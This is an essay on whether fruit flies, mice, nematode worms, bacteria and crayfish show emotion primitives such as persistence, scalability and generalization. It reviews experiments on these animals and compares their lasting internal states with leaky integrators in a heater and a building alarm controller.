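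A third description is that the fly merely has an internal variable, one of many found in animals. The review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* gives two examples. Flies that are walking slowly when a dark shape looms towards them are more likely to freeze than to flee. And flies normally prefer light, but they lose this preference, and may even avoid light, if an experimenter clips or glues their wings. Damage to other organs has no such effect, and the test involves no flying. Presumably the flies monitor whether they can fly, and avoid light when they can't because predators would easily catch them in it.

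The second example is a problem for anyone who wants the primitives to identify emotions. Being unable to fly puts the fly in a lasting condition that changes its behaviour in a situation unrelated to flight, and pushes it from approach towards avoidance. Only scalability is clearly missing, and partly clipping a wing might add that too. The experiment doesn't show that a flightless fly is in something like a state of anxiety, because a stored record of whether its wings work would produce the same result.

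Experiments on single flies also show how much a fly's response depends on what it was already doing. In *Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson's disease*, Kajtor, Billes and colleagues (2025) put individual flies in tunnels too low for jumping or flight and showed each one 40 passing shadows, each lasting two seconds, at irregular intervals. The flies stopped, slowed down, sped up or did nothing, and one group of control flies stopped in 43 per cent of trials. A central state that can produce several responses could explain this variety, but so could a simple rule based on walking speed. Flies with a mutation in the dopamine receptor Dop1R1 ignored more of the shadows than their controls did. They also walked about 20 per cent more slowly before any shadow appeared, so lower general activity could explain at least part of the difference.

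### When repetition weakens the response

Flies sometimes respond less when threats come more often, whereas a leaky integrator predicts that they will become more agitated, or at least no less. Moulin, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *A simple high-throughput method for automated detection of Drosophila melanogaster light-dependent behaviours*, kept flies in separate glass tubes crossed by infrared beams and switched off the light for one second at a time to imitate the shadow of a nearby predator. On average, wild-type flies moved more after the darkness. With 96 flies in each group, this response held steady when the darkness came every five minutes for two hours, but declined when it came every minute. In a white-eyed laboratory strain, the response faded even at the five-minute interval.

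This is habituation, a decline in response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. A single leaky store cannot produce it, so the fly needs at least one more process that reduces the response. The two sets of results need not conflict. One second of total darkness is a different stimulus from a moving paddle, and Moulin and colleagues noticed that the darkness never made their flies jump. A fly could also become more agitated over a few closely spaced shadows and still stop reacting over two hours.

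Habituation doesn't settle whether the state is an emotion, because people's fear of a harmless noise habituates and so do very simple reflexes. But it limits what an experimenter can infer from scalability. Repetition can strengthen or weaken a response, depending on the stimulus and the interval, so a graded increase under one schedule depends on that schedule as much as on the fly.

### Wall-following after isolation and shocks

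In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) adapted the open field test, which researchers have long used to study anxiety in rodents. Rats and mice in an open arena tend to stay near the walls, especially when frightened. The team filmed single flies for ten minutes in circular arenas one centimetre across. They measured how closely each fly followed the wall, which they interpret as valence, and how much it walked, which they interpret as arousal.

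They first kept male flies alone for a day, without food, on a vibrating shaker that prevented sleep. Afterwards the flies walked more and stayed closer to the wall. A day with food, rest and company, including twenty virgin females, returned both measures to their earlier levels. The team then tried the hardships separately:

- Two days of isolation or of starvation increased both measures.
- Males that already-mated females had rejected also walked more and followed the wall more closely.
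- Males that had mated and then spent two days without females walked more, but their wall-following did not change significantly.
- Tapping the arena five times increased wall-following, and a second round of tapping increased walking too.
- Ten brief electric shocks to the feet increased both. After a second set of shocks the next day, wall-following rose again but walking did not.

These results bear on most of the primitives. Different stimuli produced similar changes, which Gibson could not show with shadows. Several effects were larger after longer or repeated treatment, which suggests scalability. The changes also outlasted the treatment, although those after a shake were gone within 30 minutes. But Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues argue mainly for valence and arousal, and arousal is not one of Anderson and Adolphs's four primitives.

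The most useful result here is that wall-following and walking can vary separately. Across strains they were at best weakly correlated, whereas they should rise and fall together if the flies had only a general level of arousal. In genetic experiments, silencing a group of dopamine neurons that signal reward made flies follow the wall more closely without making them walk more. Activating the same neurons reduced both behaviors. Activating neurons that release neuropeptide F, another signal connected with reward, reduced wall-following without changing walking. An increase in negative valence would explain why wall-following goes up when reward signals go down.

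Some of the genetic results are less consistent. Extra serotonin transporter, a protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between neurons, reduced wall-following, as an earlier study had found. But reducing the supply of the transporter also reduced wall-following, which contradicts that study. According to the main text, the anti-anxiety drug diazepam reduced wall-following too, but according to a figure legend, it increased it. The text and legend also conflict on whether mating raised or lowered wall-following in the males that had been kept from females. These discrepancies may be slips, but they concern the direction of the effect.

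A larger difficulty is that the team infers a negative state from wall-following largely because wall-following increases after treatments that are unpleasant for mammals. The study was partly meant to find out whether those treatments are bad for a fly in the relevant sense. Wall-following also has other causes. The team cites earlier work in which flies in larger arenas were partly exploring the boundary, and wall-following increased with age in young flies that had not been mistreated. Starved flies walk more at least partly because a hormonal system makes them hyperactive, which helps them find food regardless of their mood.

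In the assessment published with the revised preprint by Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues, eLife's reviewers and editors described the study as "useful", the lowest of the journal's five grades of significance, and the behavioural data as "solid", a middling grade for strength of evidence. They saw the systematic comparison of stressors as the main advance over earlier fly work. They put "emotion-like states" in quotation marks and defined the phrase as behavioural responses to stressful or aversive treatments, whereas Anderson and Adolphs meant the internal state that causes the behaviour. A reader could accept all the data without accepting that such an internal state exists.

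### Air puffs change what flies avoid

The clearest case of a threat changing a fly's response to something else comes from work on vision. Tsuji, Nishizuka and Emoto (2023), in *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons*, let each fly walk on a ball surrounded by a screen of lights. Turning the ball moved a small object on the screen, so the fly could steer towards or away from it. In some trials, the fly first received ten half-second puffs of air, one per second. The puffs were unpleasant in the sense that flies avoided walking in directions that switched them on.

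Without puffs, the 26 flies showed no clear tendency to approach or avoid the object. After puffs, they turned until it was behind them. The puffs also made the flies walk more, so the team calculated an avoidance index, the distance walked away from the object divided by the total distance walked. Running faster increases both distances and leaves the index unchanged. The index rose after the puffs. The food experiment lacked this kind of measure. An event the flies felt on their bodies therefore changed how they treated a neutral object they saw afterwards, and the heater does nothing comparable.

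The aversion appeared only after more than five puffs and lasted up to six seconds, but not ten. This is much shorter than the minutes of altered behaviour that Anderson reported for the shadows, but a leaky store with a high threshold would give these numbers. With a time constant of 20 seconds and a threshold of 5.5, the store reaches the threshold after seven puffs, and after ten puffs it stays above the threshold for about eight seconds. If another response has a threshold of 1, the same store sustains it for about 42 seconds. These constants are illustrative, but they show that one state could affect vision briefly and walking for much longer.

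Tsuji and colleagues found that flies unable to make tachykinin, a small protein that neurons use as a signal, still walked more after the puffs but no longer avoided the object. The team traced the avoidance to a single cluster of neurons that release tachykinin. Puffs increased the activity of these neurons, and the sight of the object made their activity fluctuate rhythmically only after puffs. When the team used light to activate a wider group of about 50 tachykinin neurons, flies avoided the object without any puffs but did not walk significantly more.

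So the threat has at least two effects, and experimenters can remove or produce one without the other. This supports generalization but complicates the claim that flies have a central state. Disturbing a central state should change several outputs together, as disturbing the fly's daily clock does, but the tachykinin neurons behave more like one of the clock's outputs. A single state upstream may drive both the walking and the aversion, or the puffs may act on two separate pathways. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters would have to find neurons whose silencing abolishes both effects but leaves the fly able to feel the puffs, see the object and walk.

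## Integrating signals in mice, worms and bacteria

The heater and the fly both stay active after a stimulus ends because something inside them stores the sum of past signals. A rule that states produced by such integrators are not emotions would exclude the heater, but also every animal whose brain works the same way. David Anderson's laboratory, which ran the fly experiments with the moving paddle, has since found an integrator in mice, in a part of the brain that controls fighting.

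### A line attractor for aggression

If an experimenter records 100 neurons, their activity at any moment is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a 100-dimensional space. The point moves as the activity changes, and an attractor is a set of points towards which it tends to move. A point attractor is a single resting state, like the bottom of a bowl with a marble in it. A line attractor is a row of stable states, like the bottom of a level gutter. A marble pushed along the gutter stays in its new place, while one pushed up the side rolls back to where it was. The marble's position therefore records the sum of the pushes along the gutter, so a line attractor is an integrator. If the gutter slopes slightly, the marble drifts back towards one end, and the integrator is leaky.

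Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, studied neurons in VMHvl, a small region of the hypothalamus. Stimulating these neurons makes a male mouse attack and silencing them stops natural attacks, yet few of them fire specifically during an attack. The team reanalysed recordings from tiny microscopes on the heads of six male mice as each met a male intruder. They used a statistical model to reduce the neurons' activity to seven or eight dimensions and estimate how quickly each one decays. One dimension had a time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the others. About a fifth of the neurons contributed to it.

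Activity in this dimension rose as the encounter escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a mild form of aggression), and 0.82 during attack. Attacks lasted about five seconds on average, but the activity stayed high between them. After the experimenters removed the intruder, the activity faded over tens of seconds. When they introduced a second intruder 30 to 60 seconds later, the activity jumped off the line and soon returned to almost the same place on it.

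The state therefore has scalability and persistence, and it differs between individuals. Across 14 mice, the time constant accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the time they spent attacking. But these are correlations, and the recordings cannot rule out that another brain region adds up the signals and VMHvl only receives the total.

In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested this by stimulating individual neurons. Their equipment required holding the mouse's head still, which prevents fighting, so they let each mouse watch other mice fight. Watching produced a similar line attractor, and in freely moving mice about 70 per cent of the neurons contributing to it were the same as in real fights. After removing the other mice, the team used light to activate five of these neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20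 seconds between pulses. Activity along the line rose with each of the first three pulses, then stopped rising, and it did not return to its starting level between pulses.

Activating five neurons from a faster dimension had only a brief effect, and activating neurons from outside both dimensions did not move the activity along either one. When the team moved the activity to a new point on the line and then pushed it off the line, it returned to the new point. These experiments are good causal evidence that a network in VMHvl integrates signals.

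They are weaker evidence for the "affective state" in the title. The stimulation caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the restrained mice, so nobody has yet shown that moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. Vinograd and colleagues cite related work in which both the line attractor and aggression depended on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin. The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that VMHvl activity can stay raised for minutes after an intruder leaves, and that a mouse is quicker and more likely to attack a second intruder that arrives soon after the first. Both findings fit the idea that the stored signal is aggressiveness, but neither shows that the line attractor is the cause.

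### How neurons hold a signal for minutes

A neuron's electrical response to a single input usually fades in a fraction of a second, so the network needs some way to hold a signal for longer. When Vinograd and colleagues activated one contributing neuron, the activity of many others in the group rose as well. A simplified equation shows how mutual excitation slows the decay:

τs·dx/dt = −x + w·x + s(t)

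Here x is the activity of the group, s(t) is the input, τs is the time constant of a single connection, and w is the strength with which the group excites itself. Collecting the terms in x gives a leaky integrator whose time constant is

τn = τs/(1 − w)

If each connection acts for 0.1 seconds, w must be 0.999 for the group to have a time constant of 100 seconds. Lowering w to 0.99 cuts the time constant to 10 seconds, so the connections must be tuned very precisely. If each connection acts for 20 seconds, w need only be 0.8, and lowering it to 0.79 cuts the time constant only to about 95 seconds.

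Vinograd and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a detailed simulation. They could reproduce the observed time constants, roughly 50 to 200 seconds, with slow chemical signals but not with the fast ones that most models of line attractors assume. The strength of the connections also accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the time constant across eight real mice.

This mechanism is very different from a heater's, but it yields the equation for a leaky integrator. Someone who accepts a functional definition therefore cannot distinguish the mouse from the heater by saying that the heater only integrates.

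A line attractor is not enough to identify an emotion either. Neuroscientists have proposed that attractors of this kind hold the position of the eyes, which is not a plausible emotion, and *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* describes one in another part of the brain that keeps track of past rewards. Line attractors have also been linked to aggression and sexual arousal, which are plausible emotions. Nair and colleagues found one in VMHvl during mating too, with mostly different neurons. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports one in female mice whose activity increases with receptivity to mating and which comes and goes with the oestrus cycle.

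### Puffs of air to the eye

Mice can't report their feelings, so it helps to look for a similar process in people. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (2025), Kauvar, Richman and colleagues directed puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. The people received 40 puffs, each lasting about 60 milliseconds, in blocks of eight. They blinked immediately, then kept the eye partly closed for longer, and they described the puffs as unpleasant. The team regards the blink as a reflex and the later closure as part of an emotional response.

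To separate the two, the team used ketamine, an anaesthetic that at lower doses leaves people awake but detached from their experience. Four volunteers received a salt solution on one visit and 0.5 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram of body weight on another. On ketamine they still blinked and noticed the puffs, but the later closure shrank and they largely stopped describing the puffs as unpleasant.

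Kauvar and colleagues then recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. After each puff, a fast signal spread across the brain, followed by slower activity that persisted. Ketamine reduced the slower activity but left the fast signal intact. The team analysed seven of 14 comparable patients, choosing those whose late eye closure changed on ketamine and then recovered. Because this selection guaranteed the behavioural result, only the brain recordings count as new evidence. Because of this selection, the findings also may not apply to people less affected by ketamine.

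With mice, the team could give more puffs and record thousands of single neurons. Late eye closure increased over eight puffs and faded slowly afterwards, and the mice sought rewards less for some time. A combined measure of neural activity rose with each puff towards a ceiling, then took tens of seconds to return to its starting level. In mice given ketamine, each puff still produced a brief rise, but the rises no longer accumulated.

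A model of this activity fitted both conditions when the team changed only the time constant of its decay. Changing the strength of the input or the speed of the fast phase instead did not give a good fit. The formula given earlier for regularly spaced signals in the fly shows why one constant can have this effect. To take illustrative numbers, if puffs arrive every 5 seconds and each adds 1 to a leaky store, the level just after each puff settles at 4.5 with a time constant of 20 seconds. With a time constant of 2 seconds it settles at only 1.1, because almost nothing is left from earlier puffs when the next one arrives.

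These results count strongly against the principle that an integrator cannot be an emotion. In people, ketamine shortened the persistent activity and also removed much of the unpleasantness. But ketamine has many other effects, and one of those could have changed the feeling. The persistence is also not specific to emotion. A neutral tone left a trace in the mouse brain too, though a shorter one than a puff did, and ketamine also reduced that trace.

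### A worm that keeps fleeing

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. On food, it alternates between two lasting states, roaming and dwelling. When roaming, it travels long distances at a steady speed, and when dwelling, it moves back and forth over a small area. Anderson and Adolphs cite experiments that traced the two states to a circuit in which serotonin and neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, have opposite effects. Stimulating certain neurons in this circuit triggers persistent roaming. A circuit can therefore produce persistence by switching between two states, without adding up signals.

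Tee, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, found another lasting change in the worm's movement. They applied 30 volts of alternating current across six centimetres of agar, and the worms' speed rose from about 0.1 millimetres per second to between 0.2 and 0.3. The worms stayed fast for about a minute and a half after a five-second shock, and for more than two minutes after 45 seconds at 75 volts.

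Tee and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of emotion akin to fear. Persistence is clear, and they cite the longer effects of the stronger shock as evidence of scalability. But longer shocks did not always have longer effects. After four minutes at 30 volts, the worms slowed down within about 30 seconds, and a full minute at 75 volts did not speed them up. If a single leaky integrator controlled their speed, the worms should have run for longer in both cases. Tee and colleagues suspect that the worm's senses adapt to a continuing shock, because short shocks with pauses between them kept the worms fast for much longer than continuous stimulation did.

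Neuropeptides also help to end the response. Mutant worms with defective neuropeptide processing kept running for much longer after the shock. In mice, by contrast, slow signals of this kind may sustain the activity.

The evidence for the other primitives comes from how the worms responded to food. Worms usually slow down on bacteria, which they eat, but shocked worms crossed stripes of bacteria without changing speed. Tee and colleagues take this as a sign of negative valence and, more tentatively, of generalization. As with the flies that left their food, the shock may simply have made the worms run. They also fled in no consistent direction, although the alternating current ran across the whole plate, so there was no obvious escape route.

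Electricity can disturb nerves and muscles directly, which suggests another explanation. In *Modulating Behavior in C. elegans Using Electroshock and Antiepileptic Drugs*, Risley, Kelly and colleagues (2016) studied seizures by giving worms shocks that paralysed them and made their muscles twitch. At 75 volts, most of Tee and colleagues' worms slowed down during the shock and sped up only afterwards, so some of the running could be an after-effect of disrupted neurons. In a protocol from the same laboratory, *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior*, Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues (2026) call the behaviour a "persistent locomotor response", a term that fits either explanation.

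### Integral feedback in a bacterium

Bacteria can integrate signals without neurons. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a new direction. Receptors on its surface control how often it tumbles. A nutrient makes these receptors less active, so the cell tumbles less and keeps swimming straight while conditions improve.

Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, model how the receptors then adapt. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, which make the receptors more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. When a nutrient lowers the receptors' activity, they gain more tags than they lose until the activity is back at its resting level. A simplified version of this process is

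a = a₀ + m − L

dm/dt = (a₀ − a)/τ

The variable a is receptor activity, a₀ is its resting level, m is the effect of the methyl groups, and L is the effect of the nutrient. The second equation is integral control, because m accumulates the error a₀ − a. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations*, Yi and colleagues showed in 2000 that a loop of this kind is what lets the cell adapt perfectly to any constant environment. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

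dm/dt = −m/τ + L/τ

This is a leaky integrator with the nutrient as its input. The methyl groups therefore store a fading record of recent conditions.

Suppose L rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Activity drops by 1, and after a time τ only 37 per cent of the drop remains. The cell soon tumbles as often as before, although the nutrient is still present. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) describes the same return to rest under constant input. If the nutrient then disappears, m is still close to 1, so activity jumps above its resting level and the cell tumbles more than usual until it loses the extra tags. These tags act as a memory of the nutrient that briefly outlasts it.

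Bacterial chemotaxis also does fairly well on the other primitives. The response is graded, and *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that it depends on the relative change in a nutrient rather than the absolute change. Several chemicals affect the same behaviour. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) note in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* that bacteria move towards favourable conditions and away from toxic ones. This is enough for valence in its simplest form.

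### Inputs, outputs and flexibility

If integration rules out emotion in the heater, it also does so in the angry mouse and probably in the person who dislikes having air blown in their eye. If persistence is enough for an emotion, the worm has one, and perhaps the bacterium does too. Anderson and Adolphs avoid the second problem by requiring several properties together, but the bacterium arguably has most of them. It would be better to examine what the integrator connects than to treat it as a reason for or against emotion.

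| System | What lasts | What changes it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Accumulated error | Temperature | Heating power |
| Bacterium | Methyl groups on receptors | Several chemicals | Frequency of tumbling |
| Worm | Fast crawling | Electric shock | Speed, perhaps the response to food |
| Mouse in a fight | Activity along the line attractor | Meeting a rival, watching a fight | Probably sniffing, mounting and attack |
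| Mouse after air puffs | Slow activity across the brain | Air puffs, and tones to a lesser extent | Eye closure, probably reward seeking |

Anderson and Adolphs say that the causes of an emotion "fan in" and its effects "fan out". The heater has one input, whereas both a rival and a fight between other mice change the mouse's aggressive state. But requiring several inputs wouldn't exclude the bacterium, and an engineer can easily add a humidity sensor to a heater. Requiring the system to learn new inputs would be a stricter test. A mouse that has repeatedly heard a tone before a shock will freeze at the tone alone, while the bacterium's receptors fix which chemicals it responds to. None of the experiments on the line attractor or the air puffs tested whether training could make a new stimulus change the stored activity.

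The number of outputs separates the cases better. The bacterium's store changes only how often it tumbles, and the worm's speed is the only thing the shock clearly changes. In mice, air puffs affect two largely unrelated things, the eyelids and interest in rewards. The aggressive state is less convincing here than one might expect, because sniffing, mounting and attack are all directed at the same rival and the evidence that the line attractor causes them is indirect. Counting outputs also makes persistence almost irrelevant, since a state that changed ten processes for two seconds would rank above one that changed a single process for an hour.

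Finally, flexibility can mean that the integrator itself changes. The time constant differs even between genetically identical mice, and the line attractor in females depends on their hormones. Appliances can meet this criterion too, since a second control loop can adjust a heater's constants. Flexibility can also mean that the same level of the state leads to different actions in different circumstances. Nair and colleagues suggest that VMHvl may represent the intensity of a motive, while a neighbouring region, whose neurons respond briefly during particular actions, helps select the action. In their recordings, however, higher levels went with more aggressive acts, which would also happen if each act had its own threshold.

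An experimenter could test this by setting the activity to the same level each time a freely moving mouse faces a weaker rival, a stronger rival or an open exit. If the mouse attacked the weaker rival, threatened the stronger one and left through the exit, the stored signal would be guiding a choice. By contrast, a given accumulated error in the heater described earlier adds the same amount of power whatever else is in the room.

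## Crayfish that avoid the light after electric shocks

The heater fails on generalization because its stored error affects only heating. Generalization has three parts, and a system can meet one without the others. A state can carry over from one context to another, different causes can produce the same state (fan-in), and one state can have different effects (fan-out, or global modulation).

*Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) gives the crayfish's escape reflex as an example of a circuit with neither fan-in nor fan-out. A small set of neurons makes the animal shoot backwards in much the same way every time. But after many escapes, a crayfish also seems to enter a longer-lasting state, which is a better candidate for an emotion.

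### From the shock tank to the maze

In *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin* (2014), Fossat and colleagues put crayfish (*Procambarus clarkii*) in a tank between two electrodes. They passed a tenth-of-a-second burst of current through the water every five seconds, usually for half an hour. The crayfish responded with tail flips, the rapid backward movements they use to escape. The team then moved each animal to a plus-shaped, water-filled maze with two dark arms and two lit ones, and let it explore for ten minutes. They recorded how soon it first entered each arm, how long it spent there, and how often it reached the edge of a lit arm and turned back.

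Crayfish mildly prefer the dark. The 55 unshocked animals spent 36 per cent of their time in the lit arms and 43 per cent in the dark ones. Shocked crayfish either rarely explored the lit arms or soon left them. This avoidance lasted at least 30 minutes and disappeared within 90, although these times come from small groups of 5 to 18 shocked animals. In a follow-up, *Serotonin, but not dopamine, controls stress response and anxiety-like behavior in crayfish* (2015), Fossat and colleagues varied the current. Currents below 4 milliamps had no clear effect, and stronger ones had progressively larger effects. At 10 milliamps, the crayfish spent 8 per cent of their time in the lit arms, against 40 per cent for controls (N = 14).

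This is good evidence of carry-over, because tail-flipping in the shock tank could not itself have moved the crayfish into the dark arms of another tank. The flies, by contrast, left their food simply by running from a shadow. Nor had the crayfish learned to associate light with shocks. The shock tank in the 2015 experiments was lit at 15 lux, close to the 10 lux of the dark arms and far from the 50 lux of the lit ones, so any such association should have made them avoid the dark arms. Exhaustion from half an hour of tail-flipping is a more serious possibility, but shocked crayfish often walked up to a lit arm and then turned back, which a tired animal has no obvious reason to do.

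Carry-over also matters for survival, because an animal that flees from a predator may still be near it and is safer if it stays cautious in the new place. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio, 2021) cites work on amphipods, small relatives of the crayfish, in which a state like this improved survival when a predator was present.

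The Bordeaux researchers call the behaviour "anxiety-like". According to the review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, the suffix signals that researchers take no position on whether the animal consciously experiences anything.

### Does harassment cause the same state?

To test fan-in, an experimenter needs a cause other than electric shocks. In *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish* (2017), Bacqué-Cazenave, Cattaert and colleagues put pairs of males together in a small aquarium for 20 minutes. The males fought for about six minutes on average, until one retreated. In the wild the loser would leave, but in the aquarium it couldn't, and the winner kept attacking it for most of the remaining time. Afterwards the 27 losers spent 18 per cent of their time in the lit arms of the maze, compared with 30 per cent for the 27 winners and 32 per cent for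 54 crayfish that had been kept alone.

The losers' avoidance of light correlated with how often the winner approached or attacked after the fight (r = 0.55), but not with the length of the fight. As with shocks, the losers had raised brain serotonin, and a drug that blocks serotonin receptors prevented the avoidance. The table gives the main averages from the two later studies. Doctors prescribe chlordiazepoxide for anxiety.

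| Group | Time in lit arms | Brain serotonin (picograms per milligram) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: not shocked | 40% | 277 |
| 2015: shocked at 10 milliamps | 8% | 451 |
| 2015: shocked and given chlordiazepoxide | 24% | 384 |
| 2015: injected with serotonin, not shocked | 7% | 1,350 |
| 2017: kept alone | 32% | 236 |
| 2017: winners | 30% | 486 |
| 2017: losers | 18% | 691 |
| 2017: losers given chlordiazepoxide | 54% | Not reported |

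Shocks and harassment may cause the same state through repeated escape, since both shocked crayfish and those that lose fights flip their tails to escape. The 2015 study cites work on lobsters in which the neurons that command escape stimulate serotonin neurons directly, and it suggests that the same may happen in crayfish. If so, the state has a single trigger. The correlation with attacks after defeat does not rule this out, because more attacks mean more escapes. Fossat and colleagues mention unpublished observations that stressful situations without tail flips may have the same effect. A published experiment of that kind would be much better evidence of fan-in, in which different causes produce one state.

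The winners make it hard to identify the state with the amount of serotonin. They had slightly more serotonin than the shocked crayfish in the 2015 study, yet they explored the lit arms as freely as crayfish that had not fought. Comparing separate experiments is risky, though the same laboratory measured serotonin by the same method in both. It measured whole brains, so serotonin may have risen in different places in the winners and the shocked crayfish.

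### What else does the state change?

Shocks also raised the crayfish's blood glucose, which provides energy for escape. Injecting unshocked crayfish with serotonin raised their glucose and made them avoid the lit arms, whereas injecting dopamine did neither. A single intervention therefore changed both responses, as expected if they share a central state. However, the injections left about three times as much serotonin in the brain as the strongest shocks did.

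Apart from glucose, there is little evidence for fan-out. Fossat and colleagues recorded ten variables in the maze, but the ones that changed most, such as time in the light, delay before entering it and turning back at its edge, all reflect willingness to enter a lit arm. These variables may not be specific to anxiety. *Dnmt1 mediates epigenetic restriction of invasive traits in clonal crayfish*, which used a similar maze, treats its measurements as indicators of both anxiety and invasiveness, meaning traits that help a species spread into new territory.

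Aggression would be a more independent effect. *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness* (Hamilton, Kwan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which striped shore crabs spent 15 minutes in plain seawater or in seawater containing fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac. Each crab then had five minutes in an open arena, five with a mirror, and five in an arena that was half light and half dark. In the half-dark arena, untreated crabs spent 200 of the 300 seconds on the dark side, while crabs given the higher dose spent only 132 seconds there and so no longer preferred it. Fluoxetine did not significantly change the crabs' speed or their behaviour towards the mirror, which the team used as a measure of aggression.

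If a single state controlled both hiding and fighting, fluoxetine should have changed both. But the higher-dose group had only 18 crabs, which spent an average of 60 seconds close to the mirror, compared with 96 for untreated crabs. That difference could be real even though it was not statistically significant. The mirror test also always came before the light test, so the drug had less time to take effect before it. The harassed crayfish provide better evidence that hiding and fighting are separate. Those that received the serotonin blocker before the encounter still retreated from their opponents, but they did not avoid the light afterwards.

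### A building with an alarm level

An engineer could include all three parts of generalization in a building's control system. Suppose the system stores one number, the alarm level, which can be raised by a smoke detector, a forced-door sensor or a power-cut sensor. While the level is above zero, the system locks the internal doors, turns the lights to full brightness and shuts down the ventilation. The level returns to zero an hour after the last signal.

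Someone burns toast in the kitchen at two o'clock. Forty minutes later, an employee holds her card against a storeroom door at the other end of the building, and the door doesn't open as it normally would. This is carry-over, because an event in one place has changed the response to an unrelated event in another. The three sensors provide fan-in, and the locks, lights and ventilation provide fan-out. A tank of water and a maze full of water are not very different contexts, so it is a weak objection that the kitchen and storeroom are in the same building.

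The controller meets these requirements more clearly than the crayfish does, because the controller's designer can point to the number that connects the sensors to the locks. This should not surprise Adolphs, who describes the features on his list as ones someone would engineer into an artificial system to do the job of an emotion.

The example does show a problem with using fan-in alone as a threshold. Locking the doors may be sensible during a burglary but is dangerous during a fire, and the alarm level does not record which sensor raised it. A competent designer would therefore use at least two levels. Adolphs suggests that emotions evolved when brains could extract what related challenges have in common. Requiring that ability would be better than counting inputs. Electric shocks and a hostile neighbour both make it sensible for a crayfish to stay hidden, so one state can serve for both.

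The controller also cannot learn new triggers. If the power always flickers a minute before a break-in, the controller will never lock the doors at the flicker unless someone programs it to. Crayfish can learn such signals. Passantino and colleagues describe an experiment by Kawai and others in which a light came on ten seconds before a shock. Crayfish that faced the safe end of the tank learned to walk there when they saw the light. Those that faced away did not learn, because the shock made them flip backwards into safety anyway. The experiment shows that a learned signal can trigger walking, but not that it can trigger the lasting state that keeps crayfish out of lit arms.

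Finally, the alarm level affects only the equipment that engineers have connected to it. A new lift will not respond to it until an engineer connects the two. One could reply that evolution built in the crayfish's response too, since natural selection would favour hiding in the dark after danger. A fair test would therefore use a response that natural selection had not shaped. An experimenter could train crayfish to choose between two textures for food and then test whether shocks changed the choice, or could test whether shocks changed how crayfish judge an ambiguous cue.

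To close both gaps, the state must be open to learning, so that new things can cause it and it can influence newly learned behaviour. The simple controller does not meet this requirement, but a controller that learned by trial and error which settings prevented losses, with the alarm level as one of its inputs, could. The crayfish experiments do not show whether crayfish meet it.

### What an anxiety drug can show

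Chlordiazepoxide made shocked crayfish explore the lit arms again, and it had a similar effect on losers. Bacqué-Cazenave and colleagues conclude that the losers' behaviour is homologous to human anxiety, meaning that crayfish and people inherited it from a common ancestor.

The drug's effect alone cannot establish this. The drug strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons in both crustaceans and people, so it could alter any behaviour that depends on such inhibition. In people, drugs of this class also relax muscles and stop seizures, so the same reasoning would imply that whatever they suppress in a crayfish is seizure-like.

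The controls matter more than the drug's name, because the drug's success is stronger evidence of an anxiety-like state when other processes are less likely to produce the same result. If an anxiety-like state is initially judged 50 per cent likely, and the drug would stop the avoidance with probability 0.8 given such a state and 0.5 given some other process, its success raises the probability of an anxiety-like state to 62 per cent. If controls reduce the 0.5 to 0.2, the probability rises to 80 per cent instead. These numbers are only illustrative.

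Fossat and colleagues had some good controls. The effect depended on the dose, and the drug did not significantly change the walking of unshocked crayfish or their time in the light. Research on morphine shows why such controls matter. Morphine reduced crabs' responses to electric shocks, as a painkiller would, but Passantino and colleagues report that it also reduced their escape from a moving shadow. In a later experiment, crabs on morphine were limp and entered a shelter less often whether or not they received shocks there. Chlordiazepoxide cannot have worked this way, because the treated crayfish entered places they had been avoiding.

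Some of the later results fit less well with the idea that the drug only removed anxiety, which would make treated animals behave like animals that were never stressed. Treated crayfish that had been shocked recovered only to 24 per cent of their time in the light, against 40 per cent for controls, while treated losers spent 54 per cent of their time there, against 32 per cent for crayfish kept alone. These gaps may be due to chance, since the treated groups had nine and seven animals. The drug may also have made light less unpleasant to the losers, although the unshocked crayfish in the 2014 study showed no such effect.

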